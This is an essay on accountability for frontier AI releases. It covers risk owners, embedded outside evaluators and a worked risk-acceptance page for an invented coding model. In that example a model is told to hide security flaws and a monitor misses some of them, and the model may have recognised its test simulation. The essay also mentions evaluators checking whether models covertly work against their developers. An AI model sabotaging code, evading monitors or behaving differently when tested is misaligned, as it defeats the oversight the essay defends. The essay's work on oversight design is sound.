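An AI company could start by naming the person responsible for a release decision on a one-page form, which requires no new law. Researchers and campaigners have already proposed reforms that would support this, and companies have begun trials of one of them.

### Risk owners, auditors and the safety group

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It proposes that every risk have an owner, a senior manager personally responsible for managing it. A separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, would run the risk management process and challenge the owners without making risk decisions. The two jobs conflict because an executive who must approve a launch on time is poorly placed to question that approval. Anthropic's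 Responsible Scaling Officer currently does both, so the company would have to split the post to follow the framework.

The proposal also includes a board committee to oversee the executives, internal auditors who report to that committee, and outside auditors with technical skills the company may lack. The researchers warn that risk management can become "purely performative" without independent checks. That phrase also fairly describes the Nimrod's safety case.

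The company would record each risk in a register, along with the risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, and a plan of action. It would also pair each measure of a model's ability with a required level of protection. In one fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on a hacking test needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. If the company can't provide that security, it stops development. Campos and colleagues concede that linking test scores to real-world probabilities is still hard. They want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, when they face less pressure from a launch date.

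The register identifies who manages a risk but not necessarily who accepted it, so it needs one more column.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advises Google DeepMind to establish clear decision authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit, which would help outsiders trace a release to a person. It also advises OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

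The advice to OpenAI could backfire. If the leadership had to follow the group's recommendations, the group would in effect accept the risk, and responsibility would move from the chief executive to a panel that the chief executive appoints. A better rule would require the Safety and Security Committee to agree in writing whenever the chief executive wants to do less than the group recommends. The chief executive would still sign the decision, but could no longer single-handedly overrule the specialists.

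### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have moved fastest on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei called for them in September 2026, and Altman promised them at OpenAI the same month. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason: the Hugging Face incident arose long before outsiders usually test a model.

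These trials were under way or agreed by early December:

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, with six staff inside the company | Anthropic can redact some sensitive findings |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Check for four months whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
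| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access limited to what the two agree on |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks | No payment, and no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Help monitor and debug training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

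OpenAI's terms for reporting by outside assessors have improved. Under the contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed the company's written approval to publish. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings.

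Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the access still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce does not consider its access "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Having to involve OpenAI is a serious restriction, because the employee with the most worrying information may be the least willing to ask permission to share it. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

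Another problem is who pays the evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies could publish more of the evidence, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of it would help attackers or competitors. Both arguments are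 reasonable, and a form that requires specific claims would at least give evaluators something to check.

Evaluators also need some influence over the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators' findings carry little weight. A company could give those findings weight by requiring whoever signs for a release to answer the evaluators' objections in writing.

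### One page for an invented model

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to release Heron 2, a model that writes software. Testers told Heron 2 and its predecessor, Heron 1, to hide security flaws in code. Larkfield's monitor caught 188 of 200 attempts by Heron 1 but only 164 of 200 by Heron 2, so the share it missed tripled from 6 to 18 per cent. In a simulation of 30,000 ordinary tasks, the monitor did not catch Heron 2 hiding any flaws.

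By the 3/*n* rule, that clean result is compatible with the monitor catching up to one attempt per 10,000 tasks. Because the monitor catches only 82 per cent of attempts, it would miss up to another 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22 per 10,000. Larkfield plans to start with customers who run 50,000 tasks a day, or 4.5 million in 90 days. The test results are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 100 missed attempts in that period. If Heron 1 had the same clean record, its upper limit would be about 29.

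The chief executive could accept this risk on one page, dated 1 March 2027:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Risk | While writing code for customers, Heron 2 may hide a flaw that our monitor misses and an attacker later uses to break in. Our tests allow up to about 100 such flaws in 90 days. |
| Evidence | The monitor test of 12 February, the simulation of 19 February and the outside evaluators' report of 24 February. I have read all three. |
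| Gaps | We told the model to hide flaws, and the monitor may do worse when the model acts unprompted. The model may have recognised the simulation. Nobody has tested tasks that last more than a day. The evaluators think these gaps could make our figure too low. I agree, and have limited the release for that reason. |
| Signer and authority | Karen Holt, chief executive, under section 4 of Larkfield's safety framework. |
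| Concurrence | Tom Ashby, chair of the board's safety committee, concurs for the public. Each customer's head of security has concurred for that customer. |
| Conditions | No more than 50,000 tasks a day. A programmer reviews every change before use. No work on software for hospitals, power or water. |
| Expiry | 30 May 2027, or the day I leave this post if that is earlier. |
| Events that reopen the decision | A confirmed attempt to hide a flaw; a monthly test in which the monitor catches less than 75 per cent; any change to the model or monitor; a new objection from the evaluators. Access ends seven days after any of these unless I sign a new page and Ashby concurs. |
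| Consequences | A false statement on this page is grounds for my dismissal. An honest judgment that proves wrong is not. |

The page covers all seven elements of a complete acceptance. Its evidence entry can be short because the details belong in the reports it lists. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for such reports, which includes who carried out the evaluation, what it covered, what access the evaluators had and who reviewed the work.

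The release is limited because, at a million tasks a day, the tests would allow nearly 2,000 missed flaws in 90 days. The threshold for the monthly test is 75 per cent because results vary by chance. If it were 80 per cent, a monitor that catches 82 per cent on average would fail a 200-attempt test about one month in five, and Larkfield would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

A reader who still thinks 100 possible flaws are too many can use the page to challenge Holt on the number, the conditions or the decision itself.

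### The same page, badly written

Larkfield could also fill in the form without committing anyone to anything:

| Entry | Bad wording | What a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Monitoring is somewhat less effective, but residual risk remains low." | Nobody comes to harm in this sentence, and "low" has no number |
| Evidence | "Extensive internal and external testing" | No report to request, and no result for Heron 1 to compare |
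| Gaps | "No significant gaps identified" | This is hardly believable for any frontier model |
| Signer and authority | "Approved by leadership" | No one person to question |
| Concurrence | "Relevant stakeholders were consulted." | Somebody may have consulted them and ignored their objections |
| Conditions | "Appropriate safeguards are in place." | No event would count as a breach |
| Expiry | "Subject to periodic review" | The release continues if nobody does anything |
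| Events that reopen the decision | "Any material change" | The company decides afterwards what was material |
| Consequences | Left blank | The signer risks nothing by not reading the evidence |

For each entry, a reviewer can ask what fact would show it to be false. If there isn't one, the entry needs rewriting.

Precise wording can mislead too. "The monitor found no hidden flaws in 30,000 tasks" would be true of Heron 2 but would leave out the 18 per cent that the monitor misses. A reviewer can discover this only by reading the underlying tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real case. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR could see the difference because it had both versions.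 A company that publishes its acceptance pages should therefore have an outside evaluator confirm that the public and private versions support the same conclusion.

### Who could concur for the public

Ashby's concurrence is the weakest entry on the good page because nobody has chosen Ashby to agree on behalf of the people Heron 2 might harm. A user representative speaks for an identifiable group of troops, but the people Heron 2 might harm include anyone who depends on its customers' software, and they can't all agree for themselves.

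A regulator would have the best claim to do so, because voters can replace the government that oversees it. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The FAA requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A regulator could also concur with individual releases, if it had enough specialists to examine the evidence without delaying every model for months.

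In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The government can therefore act quickly after a release, but accepting a model's risk beforehand is a different role, which Congress would probably have to create and companies may resist. Mowshowitz summarizes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's leaked draft bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a release. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

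OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the power to halt a release, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. But the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the foundation owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A successful release can therefore enrich the foundation whose directors are supposed to judge its risks. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee would keep its powers after a stock market listing, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

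Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do the same job if the company extended the trust's single narrow veto to every severe risk and showed the trustees the page before approval. A trust is further from daily management than a board committee. But the public can't remove the trustees either, so the trust's claim to represent the public rests mostly on its stated purpose.

Outside evaluators may understand the model better than any of these bodies, but they should not be the ones to concur in its release. An evaluator who agreed to a release would later have to judge whether agreeing was a mistake. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) is right that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". The evaluators' job is closer to that of a weapon safety board.

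For now, the best available person to concur in a release is a named member of a board committee or trust, with a veto, a few dedicated staff and direct access to the evaluators. That person should publish the reasons for each concurrence. This check is much weaker than having a soldier's representative who can refuse a dangerous weapon, and it isn't enough for harms on the scale of a pandemic. A regulator should have to agree before a developer accepts those risks.

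### Objections to a single signer

A company could make Holt a scapegoat by dismissing him or her after a disaster and changing nothing else. The page gives Holt some protection because it records the evidence, the advice and Ashby's concurrence. If a manager hid a failed test, investigators could find that it was missing from the report Holt read. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people over the Nimrod, which shows that tracing signatures can lead to more than one person at fault. The company should also remain liable for the harm, even if it dismisses an executive.

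Holt might instead become too cautious and refuse useful models to protect a career. That is a danger in a government office, but investors and customers press a chief executive to release, so a little more caution would probably improve the balance. The page's rule on consequences also helps. Larkfield could also require a signed page for each refusal, stating the expected losses from the delay, to make excessive caution visible.

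Making sure that a signer understands the page is harder. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news, so senior executives may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk. Holt could read every document and still not learn what an engineer had noticed. Larkfield should let the evaluators and any dissenting employee brief Holt without their managers present, and Holt should write the risk sentence personally. Even a diligent signer will accept some risks that no one can describe, because nobody fully understands how a frontier model works.

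The last objection is that a company will choose a signer who is willing to sign. Larkfield's directors could appoint a chief executive known for fast launches, or replace Holt after an inconvenient refusal. This is harder to do if the signer must hold a fixed office, rather than being a delegate executives pick for each release, and if the company must announce any change of signer and list the outgoing signer's recent refusals. Neither measure can stop directors who want the risk taken. Only someone who can refuse the release and whom the directors can't replace could stop them, and no American AI company has to obtain such a person's agreement before an ordinary release.
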